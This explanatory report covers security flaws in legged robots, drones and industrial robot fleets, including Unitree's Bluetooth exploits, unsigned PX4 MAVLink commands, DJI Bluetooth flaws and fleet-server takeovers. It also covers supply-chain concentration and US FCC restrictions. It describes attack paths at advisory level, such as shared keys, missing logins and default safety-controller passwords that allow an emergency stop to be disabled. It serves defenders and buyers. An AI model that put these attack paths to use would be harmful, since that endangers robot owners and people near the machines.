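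The Bluetooth attack originally depended on Unitree's cloud. A phone needed a robot's secret key to configure the robot, and the cloud gave that key to any Unitree account without checking whether the account owned the robot. Because the attacker had to obtain a key for each robot, Unitree had probably replaced the shared key from UniPwn on the G1 by then. If so, it had fixed Yarbo's mistake of sharing credentials across machines but made SharkNinja's mistake of not checking ownership on the server.

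Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his own timeline, which places the change only between 1 July and 6 August. According to The Hacker News, an attacker using the cloud now needs an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The check cannot recall keys that the cloud had already released, so anyone who collected some before July could still use them, unless Unitree has changed the keys or the robot's firmware blocks the rest of the attack.

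The memory error is in the robot's firmware. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it himself (Modern Robotics). The update is still worth installing on a G1 EDU, because it is the only fix available for that part of the flaw.

Both catalogue entries name only one affected model, the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1. Paganini wrote that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but nobody has shown whether the standard G1 is vulnerable.

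### Whether one robot can take over the next

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable and warned of a "robot botnet that spreads without user intervention". Because the same key works on every robot, a compromised robot can use it to compromise others nearby.

The published UniPwn demonstration only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum describes no test in which one robot took over another. Spread across a fleet is therefore an inference, although a strong one, and later accounts have obscured this. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of the field, cites UniPwn as research that "demonstrated wormable exploits" able to cross fleets.

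Two other tests come closer. Laflamme tried his attack from one G1 to another in the same room. At GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai, the Darknavy team hijacked a humanoid with spoken commands, and it passed the attack over a short-range wireless link to a second robot that was not connected to the network. The second robot was compromised within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. These tests support the claim that one robot can pass an attack to another, but they do not establish how far an attack would spread, because the researchers chose the robots and placed them near each other.

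The official labels don't settle the matter either. Two of UniPwn's several catalogue entries cover closely related command injections that start from the same Bluetooth setup. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) marks one as not automatable, while CISA marks the other as automatable, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025). Fleet operators should not give either label much weight.

How far an attack spreads depends mainly on how many other robots each compromised robot takes over, on average, before someone stops it. That average depends on how many robots come within range, what share of them are vulnerable, and what share of attempts succeed.

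$$R = \text{robots in range} \times \text{share vulnerable} \times \text{share of attempts that succeed}$$

Suppose a robot in a university laboratory comes within range of six others, three of which run vulnerable firmware, and two in three attempts to infect a vulnerable robot succeed. Then *R* is 2, and the attack can spread through the laboratory. If the staff update all but one of the six, *R* drops to about 0.7, and the spread will usually die out. For a robot alone in a shop window, *R* is zero. These figures are invented, but they show why updating most of a group protects even the robots that miss the update. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* likewise says that real spread depends on configuration, patching and how operators run their machines.

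Legged robots tend to be clustered. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went into research, education and consumer use in 2024, according to an engineer whom Qiao quotes, and a laboratory or campus may keep a dozen in one building. An attack could compromise all of them in an afternoon without reaching the next town. It would spread further if someone took a compromised robot to a trade fair or if, as AHA! considers possible, an attacker steered one towards others.

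The two named attacks also differ in how a maker could stop them. UniPwn involves no server, so only new firmware on each robot can stop it. In UniBLEed, spreading to each new robot required another key from Unitree's cloud. Laflamme confirmed that the ownership check breaks the exact sequence he tested. A worm that depends on the maker's server at every step is much easier to contain, provided the maker notices it.

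No published account describes robots infecting one another outside a test. Rescana's alert about UniBLEed reports only demonstrations by researchers, with no use by criminals or state-backed groups, although its title, *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, suggests otherwise. The lack of reports is somewhat reassuring because people would notice a fleet of misbehaving humanoids, but they might not notice an intruder who only watched through the cameras.

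### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published on 27 July, describes three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls the robot. An attacker must be on the robot's local network to exploit any of them.

The most basic flaw, with a score of 8.7, is missing authentication. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger the emergency stop. Another flaw, with a score of 7.7, let someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed while the real operator was connected. The last, also rated 8.7, let an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. On a military robot this may be the worst of the three, because the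 operator would normally stop the robot if something went wrong.

INCIBE listed no solution in July. Modern Robotics checked the advisory again for its 4 December 2026 article and still found no reported fix. Ghost Robotics could have repaired military customers' robots without announcing it, so the public record cannot show that every Vision 60 remains vulnerable. A customer should ask the company for a written answer on each of the three catalogue numbers.

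Nine months earlier, two of the same researchers and a team from the company Ethonshield had reported three other flaws, in version 0.27.2 (INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025)). The most serious, rated 9.2, was a control link without encryption or authentication, on a robot that operators can reach over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. INCIBE listed no solution for those flaws either. It is unclear whether version 5.5.0 fixed them, but that version was also missing a login, so Ghost Robotics had not solved the general problem of missing authentication. INCIBE records no exploitation of any of the six flaws.

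### Spot's published design

Boston Dynamics sells Spot, a four-legged robot often used for industrial inspection. The company's security paper, *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), covers Spot's software release 4.0 and addresses most of the failures in the Unitree record.

Each Spot ships with its own Wi-Fi passphrase and storage encryption keys, and a login token works only on the robot that issued it. Someone who extracts these secrets from one Spot should therefore not be able to use them against another. In UniPwn, by contrast, one key gave access to the setup of every robot.

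Boston Dynamics keeps a way to service Spot remotely, as Unitree did with the Go1, but it documents the access and promises to use it only with advance notice and the customer's consent. Its staff need credentials that apply to one robot and soon expire, and the system logs who received them. Customers can also block the connection without affecting the robot's normal operation.

Spot accepts only signed updates, and an administrator installs them by hand, so there is no over-the-air channel to hijack. This is more work for customers, and careless ones may fall behind on updates. Whenever Spot starts, it checks that its software comes from Boston Dynamics, and it won't run if someone has altered it. Any temporary change an intruder made would disappear at the next restart, but on the Go2, a program planted through the middleware flaw survived a restart.

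The paper also lists some limits. Spot has a firewall between itself and the equipment mounted on it, but none between the pieces of equipment. Some traffic that Spot forwards to outside services is unencrypted. A thief with unlimited time might still find a way to read the robot's data.

All of this is the maker's own account of how it designed the product. Outsiders discovered UniPwn, UniBLEed and the Vision 60 flaws by taking robots apart and finding that they did not behave as they should. *Spot Robot*, a page from the reseller MFE Inspection Solutions, mentions an audit by outside security experts. A buyer should ask to read the audit report, including its date, scope and list of unresolved findings.

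The thin public record on Spot has other possible explanations besides good security. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A Go1 started at $2,500, and Spot costs far more. Unitree also paid Laflamme for his findings, while Boston Dynamics pays no bounties. Boston Dynamics' *Vulnerability Reporting* requires anyone who submits a flaw to agree not to reveal its details until the company can confirm a complete repair. This protects customers while engineers work on a fix, but a flaw the company never fully repairs might never become public.

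Legged robots have had little direct testing. Sabouri compared six commercial platforms using public documents and previously disclosed flaws, without testing any of them. Of the roughly 130 sources in the survey, only 15 had direct experimental evidence from four-legged robots. The Chinese maker Deep Robotics has appeared in the news much less often than Unitree, but according to Qiao, Darknavy gained control of one of the company's Lite-series robots within an hour.

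Spot is probably better protected than the Unitree robots against shared secrets and tampered updates, because its design includes specific protections against both that an outside tester could check. The small number of published flaws in Spot adds little support to that judgement. Unitree's long list reflects real failures, but also how many people have looked for them. A fair comparison would need the same independent test on both makers' robots, and nobody has published one.

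## Checking the record on drones and industrial robots

An attacker usually has to be near a legged robot to exploit its published flaws. The same is true of most small drones, because the pilot's controller connects to the aircraft directly by radio. Industrial robots mostly run on private networks behind a company's firewall. These barriers keep out most strangers, but a single computer often directs many of these machines, and whoever controls it may not need to attack them one by one.

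### Reading, interrupting and commanding a drone

Reports of a "hacked" drone can mean that someone read its data, interrupted its link or commanded it.

Reading a drone's data often requires no security flaw. The United States and the European Union require most drones to broadcast an identity and a position, and one receiver can log every such drone in range. It is a security failure when a drone exposes secret data, as in an August 2026 NVD entry on 16 DJI models. Someone within Bluetooth range could pick up their Wi-Fi credentials while the owner connected to the drone with DJI's app.

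Interrupting means breaking the link between pilot and aircraft. A jammer does this with radio noise, which can affect every receiver in range on the same frequency. Exploiting a software flaw can be more selective. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26673* (2026) describes a way to overload the radio link of five older DJI models, including the Spark and the Mavic Mini, until the drone's software stops responding or restarts.

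Commanding a drone means making it do what the attacker wants. In an early demonstration over a stadium in Austin, researchers used about $1,000 of equipment to steer a drone by feeding it false GPS signals, a method called spoofing (Scientific American's *Researchers hack drones. A science project anyone?*). Spoofing makes a drone miscalculate its position, but it doesn't give the attacker access to the drone's software.

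| Action | What an attacker needs | Shown for several aircraft at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading broadcast identity and position | A receiver in range | Yes, by design |
| Reading a secret, such as a Wi-Fi password | A flaw, and presence nearby | No |
| Interrupting the link | A jammer or a flaw | With a jammer; the software flaws are documented for single aircraft |
| Commanding the aircraft | A flaw or false navigation signals | No |

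The "no" entries refer to the flaws in this section, and someone may have done more without publishing it. The DJI machines Azdoufal reached were vacuum cleaners that took commands through DJI's servers, so his access is not evidence that he could have flown anyone's drone.

### Flight software that many makers share

PX4 and ArduPilot are free, open-source autopilots that manufacturers build into their aircraft. Both use a protocol called MAVLink to exchange commands and status reports with the pilot's computer, called the ground station. Vehicles that use PX4 range from self-driving trucks to military-grade drones, according to the abstract of Nefeli Georgilas's DEF CON talk on remotely exploitable PX4 flaws (UNLV).

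In the most serious recent advisory on PX4, CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the problem is that MAVLink does not require senders to prove who they are by default. Anyone who can reach the MAVLink interface can therefore send any message, including some that run commands on the flight computer. If message signing is turned on, the autopilot rejects every unsigned message. CISA scored the vulnerability 9.8 out of 10 for severity and knew of no exploitation.

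PX4 recommends signing messages on every link except a USB cable. A software update alone isn't enough, because a manufacturer or operator has to configure signing on each aircraft. Signing also depends on a secret key. If an operator saves time by loading the same key onto 40 drones, one captured drone could expose the other 39.

CYVIATION (2026), the company that found the problem, announced it as a discovery "Preventing Potential Hacker Takeovers". CISA's advisory is weaker evidence than that suggests, because the only affected version it lists is a PX4 build that runs in a simulator, and it describes no test on a flying aircraft. Still, the default is part of the protocol, so real drones without signing are very probably exposed too. An attacker's range depends on the link. A short-range radio limits it to a few kilometres at most, but a drone flown over a mobile network may be reachable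 from anywhere if the network is badly configured.

Another PX4 flaw does need an update. In versions before 1.17.0-rc2, anyone connected through MAVLink could read, change or delete files on the flight controller without logging in (Vulners' *CVE-2026-32709*). The "rc" means release candidate, a test version, so a commercial operator may reasonably prefer to wait for the stable release. Until then, message signing and a well-protected link are the main defences.

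ArduPilot also had a critical entry in July 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-38971* (2026) gives a score of 9.1 to an error in versions of ArduPilot's fixed-wing autopilot up to 4.6.3, which makes the software read beyond the memory set aside for it. Errors of this kind don't normally let an attacker take control of the aircraft, but they can leak data or crash a program, and a software crash in flight is serious.

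An attacker may be able to reach a whole fleet of drones through the ground station. Aleks (2026) audited six widely used ground-station and drone middleware programs and made 14 findings, which he traces to the same misplaced trust in data from the aircraft. One infected drone could take over the operator's computer and, from there, reach the rest of the fleet. Because he audited software, the evidence is stronger for the takeover of the computer than for the spread to a fleet. Operators have good reason to treat the ground station as part of the fleet by updating it promptly and not using it for email.

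### DJI's aircraft

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, does not depend on PX4, but its drones have separate flaws. The 16 models with the readable Wi-Fi credentials also accept certain Bluetooth commands without authentication, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-78306*. Someone nearby can therefore change a drone's Wi-Fi settings or cut the pilot's wireless control and video during a flight. The entry documents this interruption but lists flight commands only as something the attacker could "potentially" issue, so control of the flight is an inference.

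According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), the affected DJI models all contain the same fixed login for a file service. Yarbo's shared login opened a server on the internet, but DJI's works only from the drone's own network or a USB connection, which limits who can use it. An intruder could fill the drone's storage with files that a factory reset does not remove. The drone would then stop recording flights, which matters to police forces and inspection companies that rely on those records. It may also be unable to install later updates, including the firmware update needed to fix the flaw.

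It is unclear whether DJI has repaired these flaws. NVD lists the last firmware version known to be affected for each model, from 01.00.0400 for the Neo to 01.07.0200 for the Mini 2, and recommends updating. On 21 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78306* still listed no fixed version and no sign of exploitation. Owners should install newer firmware because it may contain the repair, though they cannot confirm from the catalogue that it does.

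Prospects are worse for older aircraft. NVD's *CVE-2026-1743* (2026) describes a pairing flaw in DJI's Spark, Mavic Air, Mavic Mini and Mini SE that lets an attacker get past authentication with recorded traffic. The attack is difficult, but the method is public, and DJI did not respond to the person who reported it.

These entries contrast with the results of a security test that DJI announced on 4 June 2026. According to DJI, the US security company OnDefend spent five months attacking two of its drones, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, and found no critical, high or medium risks. OnDefend saw "no viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization". In August, the Air 3S appeared on the list of drones that accept Bluetooth commands without authentication.

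The two results may be compatible. OnDefend tested particular firmware versions, finished in March, and reported ten low-risk findings, some about wireless protection. It may have seen part of the problem and judged it minor. OnDefend bought the consumer drones in ordinary shops, which made it harder for DJI to supply specially prepared units. But DJI commissioned the work while contesting a US restriction on its products, and the announcement is DJI's own summary. A buyer who relies on such a test should read the full report and check whether the tester covered Bluetooth.

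### IOActive's early work

Research on industrial robots is older than most of the drone record. In 2017, researchers at IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH, Rethink Robotics and Universal Robots, and found nearly 50 flaws. The robots had unencrypted connections, unsigned firmware updates and network services that required no login. The team also successfully attacked collaborative robots, or cobots, arms designed to work next to people without a safety fence.

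Four of the six makers replied. Two of them promised repairs but never delivered them, and one flaw was patched more than a year later.

In 2018, IOActive demonstrated ransomware on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper to show how a criminal could make money from a robot. Ordinary ransomware locks files, so a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. A robot may hold no valuable files, but IOActive's program blocked the factory reset, so the owner would be paying to get a working machine back. NAO and Pepper mostly greet customers and teach classes, and an idle Pepper costs a shop little. The same method would cause far greater losses on a production line, but IOActive did not demonstrate it there.

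In the same year, IOActive contributed to the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which accounts for safety and a robot's surroundings. It has not replaced CVSS. The 2026 advisories on PX4 and Universal Robots both give only CVSS scores.

### Universal Robots' arms

On 11 May 2026, Universal Robots, one of the companies in the 2017 study, disclosed a critical command injection flaw in PolyScope 5, the software its cobots run. In versions before 5.25.1, an outsider could run commands on the robot without logging in, through a remote control service called the Dashboard Server (Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026)). The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

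An attacker can exploit the flaw only if someone has enabled the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach it over the network, which a company firewall normally prevents from outside. Customers who cannot update immediately can turn the server off or restrict access to a few trusted computers. CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) followed three days later and listed the product as used worldwide in critical manufacturing. Nobody had reported exploitation to CISA by the time Universal Robots published its advisory.

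In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, said that factory networks are often "flat", meaning that nothing separates one machine from another. An intruder who gets in through an office laptop may then reach every robot in the building. She warned that the damage could spread from one cobot to a whole fleet and the equipment attached to it. Neither the advisory nor the article describes a test on more than one cobot, so the headline's claim about fleets is an inference. It is sound for a flat network with many unpatched arms, but it fails where a firewall isolates each work cell.

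### Mobile robots and the server that directs them

A fleet manager, a server on the customer's premises, assigns jobs to the carts that move goods around a warehouse and keeps them from blocking each other. A fault in this server can stop all the carts, and an intruder who breaks into it can misdirect them.

The Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) sells such carts and a fleet manager called MiR Fleet. Recent advisories show that flaws often affect both.

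| Flaw | Login needed? | Carts affected? | MiR Fleet affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection, score 8.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File extraction, score 6.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overly detailed error pages, score 5.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redirect to outside websites | No login listed | Yes | Yes |

The command injection is the most serious flaw. In all versions before 3.0.0, anyone with a user account could run commands on the operating system of a cart or the fleet server (MiR's *MSA-16* (2024)). The login requirement keeps the score below 9, but it may not be much of an obstacle in a warehouse where a whole shift uses one password. Version 3.0.0 fixes the file extraction (MiR's *MSA-13*) and the error pages (MiR's *MSA-17*). The redirect, which could help an attacker send staff to a fake login page, came later (Vulners).

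MiR disclosed the command injection flaw in March 2024, but its CVE number dates from 2025. A customer who relied on the CVE catalogue, or on a scanner that uses it, would have learned of the flaw at least nine months late. Operators should therefore also subscribe to the maker's advisories.

An older advisory, CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, lists ten flaws in carts and fleet servers running software older than version 2.10.2.1. One of them undermines the safety-rated controller, the protection that most distinguishes industrial robots from home robots. Many industrial machines have this separate, deliberately simple computer, which stops the motors if a scanner detects a person or someone presses the emergency stop. It should work even when an intruder controls the main computer. But MiR carts shipped before June 2020 had a default password on this controller,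 and someone on the robot's internal network could have used it to disable the emergency stop. An operator with carts of that age should confirm that someone has changed the password.

GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) describes how an attacker could derive access tokens from publicly known default credentials and use them to read a cart's stored maps. It also affects robots from EasyRobotics and UVD Robots, so those companies' customers need to watch advisories about MiR too.

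The clearest case of an exposed fleet manager comes from hospitals. Aethon's TUG robots carry medicines, meals and laundry, and a Home Base Server directs all the robots at a site. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* describes five flaws in versions before 24. The worst let an attacker control the robots through the server without logging in, and another let the attacker create administrator accounts. According to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*, most hospitals had two or three dozen TUGs, and thousands were in service. Each hospital had its own server, so an attacker would have had to repeat the intrusion at other hospitals to reach more than dozens of robots. Some hospitals had connected the server to the open internet, although the system does not need this.

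Aethon told CyberScoop that its system "does not interact with any sensitive data", but Cynerio, the health-security company that found the flaws, had seen hospital maps and pictures and video from the robots' cameras, which many patients would call sensitive. Aethon's repair was unusually thorough. The company checked every site that used the product, made sure that firewalls were active and installed version 24. This plan was already in place when the US health department issued its alert on 13 April 2022 (HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022)). A company with a few dozen known customers can check every site this way, but a vacuum cleaner maker with a million anonymous owners cannot.

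### Why a factory repairs its robots slowly

The PX4 default, the Universal Robots flaw and the Aethon server flaw all have a severity score of 9.8, but they differ in reach. An attacker needs a path to one aircraft for PX4, into one factory for Universal Robots, and to one server that moves every robot in a hospital for Aethon. The fleet server should usually be secured first.

A closed network gives the operator some time, because an outsider must get into it before using any of these flaws. It can also encourage the operator to put off updates. Updating a cobot is more disruptive than updating a vacuum cleaner, since it may mean stopping a line and retesting the whole work cell, including its safety functions, so many companies wait for a planned shutdown. Industrial robots also stay in use for ten years or more, often longer than their software is maintained. Two of the ten flaws in CISA's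 older MiR advisory were Linux errors numbered in the public catalogue in 2017, three years before the MiR-specific flaws listed with them.

Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) contrasts today's networked robot with the old robot cell, which had a fence, a controller and an emergency stop. The fence protected people from the robot's ordinary mistakes, but it wasn't designed to keep out an intruder on the network, and cobots have no fence.

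### Why few flaws in fleet managers are public

Tokay0 could buy two Shark vacuums and test them at home, but a fleet manager comes with an installation contract, and its owner has little reason to let a stranger attack it. Cynerio found the Aethon flaws only because a hospital had hired it for a security audit and a researcher noticed odd network traffic from the elevators and doors. MiR credits its three older advisories to Lockheed Martin's internal attack team. Flaws in fleet servers may otherwise go unnoticed for years or stay in confidential audit reports.

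CISA usually states that it knows of no public exploitation, but this statement has a similar limitation. A company whose carts stop for an afternoon may restart the server without reporting the incident.

For drones, the main gap in the public record is information about the finished aircraft rather than the software they share. PX4 publishes its flaws and a guide to securing the software, but there is no public list of commercial drones that ship with message signing switched on. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) doesn't name any aircraft. A fleet operator has to ask the manufacturer which autopilot the drone uses, which version it runs, whether signing is on, and whether each aircraft has its own key.

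## Tracing the makers, components and cloud services that machines share

Buyers can't tell from the name on a drone which autopilot it uses, and the software and servers that most robots depend on are just as hard to identify. To work out how many machines one flaw could affect, an operator has to list what the machines share at four levels: the maker, the code base, the outside components and middleware, and the cloud platform.

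### Listing a fleet's dependencies

The maker is the company that builds the machine and can change its software, and it may not be the company that sells it. In *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, Moon (2026) reported on several companies suspected of selling DJI products this way. An operator who buys from two such companies to avoid relying on one supplier may still get all their drones from the same maker. In the United States, the label on a radio device usually carries an identification number from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. The public filing for that number names the applicant and often includes photographs of the inside of the device.

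According to NVD, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the code of the MIT Cheetah, a research robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The code has since split into two main branches, one for the G1 humanoid and one for the Go2 robot dog. A flaw can affect both robots if it predates the split or if engineers copied it from one branch to the other. UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw of 2025, affected both. Unitree may well have written the faulty Bluetooth setup itself, so the firmware's origin in MIT's code does not make MIT responsible for the flaw.

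Outside components are the parts a maker takes from someone else. Makers in many countries, for example, use ROS 2 as their middleware. ROS 2 normally sends data through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an open standard with several competing implementations. Unitree's G1 also uses DDS. A bug in one implementation affects only robots that use that implementation, while a weak default in the standard can affect robots from makers that have never dealt with each other. Gong and colleagues cite a published study of a tampered package for SROS2, the security tools of ROS 2, as a compromise of the robot software supply chain.

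Outside components can also be hardware. In June 2026, the US chip company Nvidia revealed a reference design, a blueprint for other companies to build on, for a humanoid with a Unitree chassis, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). A robot built from it could carry an American brand but still depend on Unitree for its moving parts.

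The cloud platform is the hardest level to trace. Platform companies such as Tuya supply appliance brands with a finished app, user accounts and servers, so competing products may depend on one service. Other makers rent general-purpose services and build their own system on top. The G1's software, for instance, includes a toolkit for streaming video through Amazon Kinesis. A fault in the platform itself could expose every brand on it, while a maker's own mistake on rented servers, as in the Shark case, affects only that maker's customers. The app's publisher, the privacy policy and the server names in a robot's network traffic often reveal which platform the robot uses.

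Suppose a hospital has 30 delivery carts of brand A, 20 floor cleaners of brand B and 10 robot dogs of brand C. Brand A's factory also builds the cleaners, though with different firmware. The carts take orders from a server in the basement, while the cleaners and dogs use the same cloud platform. If $s_i$ is the share of the machines in group $i$, the chance that two machines picked at random belong to the same group is

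$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is.

| Level | Carts (30) | Cleaners (20) | Robot dogs (10) | Largest group | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | A | B | C | 30 | 39% |
| Maker | A | A | C | 50 | 72% |
| Code base | First | Second | Third | 30 | 39% |
| Middleware | ROS 2 | ROS 2 | ROS 2 | 60 | 100% |
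| Cloud platform | None, own server | X | X | 30 | 50% |

One company can change the software on 50 of this invented hospital's 60 machines, even though the hospital's risk seems fairly well spread when judged by brand alone. The 100% figure for middleware overstates the risk if the robots run different versions or sit on separate networks, so a full inventory should also record the version of each component.

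### How concentrated the markets are

The best recent figures are for humanoids. About 15,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Unitree and the Chinese company AGIBOT shipped more than 5,000 each, together over two-thirds of the total, while Tesla and Figure AI shipped a few hundred each at most. The report also cites a Barclays estimate that China accounted for about 85% of humanoid deployments that year. Near the top, it describes a figure of roughly 85% as "global market share", which readers could mistake for a share of revenue.

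Omdia's count casts doubt on the figure from researchers at Darknavy of more than 50,000 sales of the G1 alone by December 2025, since all makers worldwide together shipped less than a third of that number in 2025. Production is rising fast, however. AGIBOT had built its 15,000th robot by June 2026, according to *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* (Jungco, 2026). That figure counts every robot the company has ever built, so it doesn't measure market share.

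| Machines | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, by country | China, about 85% in 2025 | Deployments |
| Humanoids, by maker | Unitree and AGIBOT, over a third each in 2025 | Units shipped |
| Drones | DJI, more than half of US commercial drones in 2026 | Sales, apparently in units |

The drone figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026) and is only a rough guide. It covers one country, and sales are a poor measure of drones in use because older aircraft keep flying for years.

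Calculating a defensible share for four-legged robots or robot vacuums would require counting every maker's machines by the same method, and security research does not provide such a count. For example, Tokay0's 1.5 million Shark serial numbers cover only connected machines from one brand in one cloud region, and there is no total to divide them by.

A maker's share of humanoid robots indicates how many of them one engineering mistake could affect, while a country's share indicates how many depend on companies that one government can pressure.

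### Careless engineering and legitimate access

Public debate often mixes up two concerns about shared dependencies. One is accidental insecurity, in which a maker leaves out a check or reuses a key and copies the mistake onto thousands of machines. The other is that a maker, or a government with power over it, might use access the maker legitimately holds.

Repairs protect against software flaws, but not against the maker itself. Even if Unitree or DJI wrote flawless software, the company could still send new firmware to its machines and read whatever they upload. Signed updates don't prevent this, because the maker holds the signing key. Switching to an honest maker doesn't protect against bugs in that maker's software.

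A researcher can demonstrate a missing ownership check on two vacuum cleaners at home, but misuse of legitimate access may leave no trace that an owner would recognise, because the command comes from the right server with the right credentials. Anyone judging that risk has to consider what the maker can do, which governments can compel it and what those governments would gain. A European hospital could reasonably ask the same questions about an American maker.

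The hidden remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 gave the company a way into its customers' robots, and poor engineering let outsiders use it too. Unitree shut out the outsiders by revoking the access token, but customers still had to trust Unitree. Boston Dynamics partly addresses this problem with Spot, which keeps working normally when a customer blocks the company's service connection.

### What the Unitree G1 sends

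In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, including Makris and Finisterre, recorded the data that a Unitree G1 sent over the internet. The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected automatically after an interruption. During a ten-minute capture on 9 September, it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. Each report listed the battery's voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, the running services, and how busy the computer was.

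The G1's cameras, microphones and laser scanner feed data into its internal network, and anyone on the same local network could listen in. The researchers write that their limited inspection did not let them confirm that these recordings went to the outside servers, so the capture does not fully support the paper's description of the robot as a "trojan horse" for surveillance. Later accounts omit the researchers' caveat. A caption in Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview from a security company, states that researchers found the G1 transmitting audio and video, although the article's main text says only "potentially".

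One detail in the paper remains puzzling. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages

$$\frac{4{,}600 \times 8}{300} \approx 123 \text{ bits per second,}$$

but the paper gives a rate of about 1.03 million bits per second for the main server, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher number could describe a short burst or a measuring error. It could also mean that the robot sent something else that the team did not decode, and a connection of that speed can carry compressed video.

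An operator can investigate this without breaking any encryption, because a firewall records how much data leaves a robot. The reports alone would total about 1.3 megabytes a day, while a steady 1.03 million bits per second would total about 11 gigabytes a day. Several days of measurement, with the robot both idle and in use, would be much more informative than the ten minutes in the paper.

The researchers reported their findings to Unitree before publication, but the paper includes no reply. Unitree's announcement of security fixes in late September does not make clear what the robot sends or why, so customers should ask Unitree for a written list of what data the robot sends and where, and for a way to turn the reports off.

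The capture is good evidence that a G1 with the firmware of that time reported its condition to outside servers without telling its operator. Many connected machines send such reports for maintenance. A laboratory may not mind, but a factory might, because data on joint movements and running services reveal when and how hard the factory is working. The paper also argues that the G1 breaches European privacy law. That argument is weak for joint temperatures, which are hardly personal data. It would be strong for recordings of people, but the team did not confirm any.

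The traffic also does not prove that any government received the data. The paper points out that Chinese law could give the state access to data on Chinese infrastructure. That is a fair reason to keep a G1 out of a sensitive building, but the paper offers no evidence that the state has demanded data from Unitree.

### US restrictions on foreign drones and robots

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and a product on that list cannot get a new authorisation. For years the list mainly named companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also included categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them, as the law firm Wiley explains in its *Covered List Roundup* of October 2026.

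| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and critical drone components join the Covered List | In force for new models, with exceptions |
| 17 and 21 July 2026 | The FCC would stop imports and marketing of some drones it had already authorised | Proposed |
| 28 July 2026 | Foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" join the Covered List | In force for new models |
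| 13 October 2026 | Devices may not contain certain logic-bearing components from companies named on the list | In force |

The FCC's notice of 28 July 2026 exempts several kinds of drones from the listing: toy drones, drones on a Pentagon-approved list, drones that meet a US-content standard, and any that the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security has conditionally approved. The approved-list and US-content exemptions run until 1 January 2028. One of the July proposals covers equipment named in the 2025 defence act (FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026), and the other covers "military-grade" drones, including those able to fly in swarms (FCC, 2026). In late October, *Covered List Roundup* still described the permanent rules for already authorised equipment as pending.

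The FCC's fact sheet on robots defines advanced robotic devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds. Robot vacuums are also covered, according to *New FCC Ban Is Coming For Your Robot Vacuum Cleaners Right Now* (Hawkins, 2026). A fixed factory arm seems to fall outside the definition. The restriction depends on where a robot is made, so a new warehouse cart built in Denmark would need approval just as one built in China would. But Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that observers widely understand the restriction as aimed at China.

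Owners can still use the robots they have, and shops can still import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, so press reports of a "ban" can mislead owners. The listing also does not affect federal government purchases. A maker of new models can apply to the Department of War for conditional approval, but *Covered List Roundup* reports that applicants must commit to moving production to the United States. In October the FCC granted its first waiver allowing hardware changes to an authorised robot, apparently the waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots described in TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

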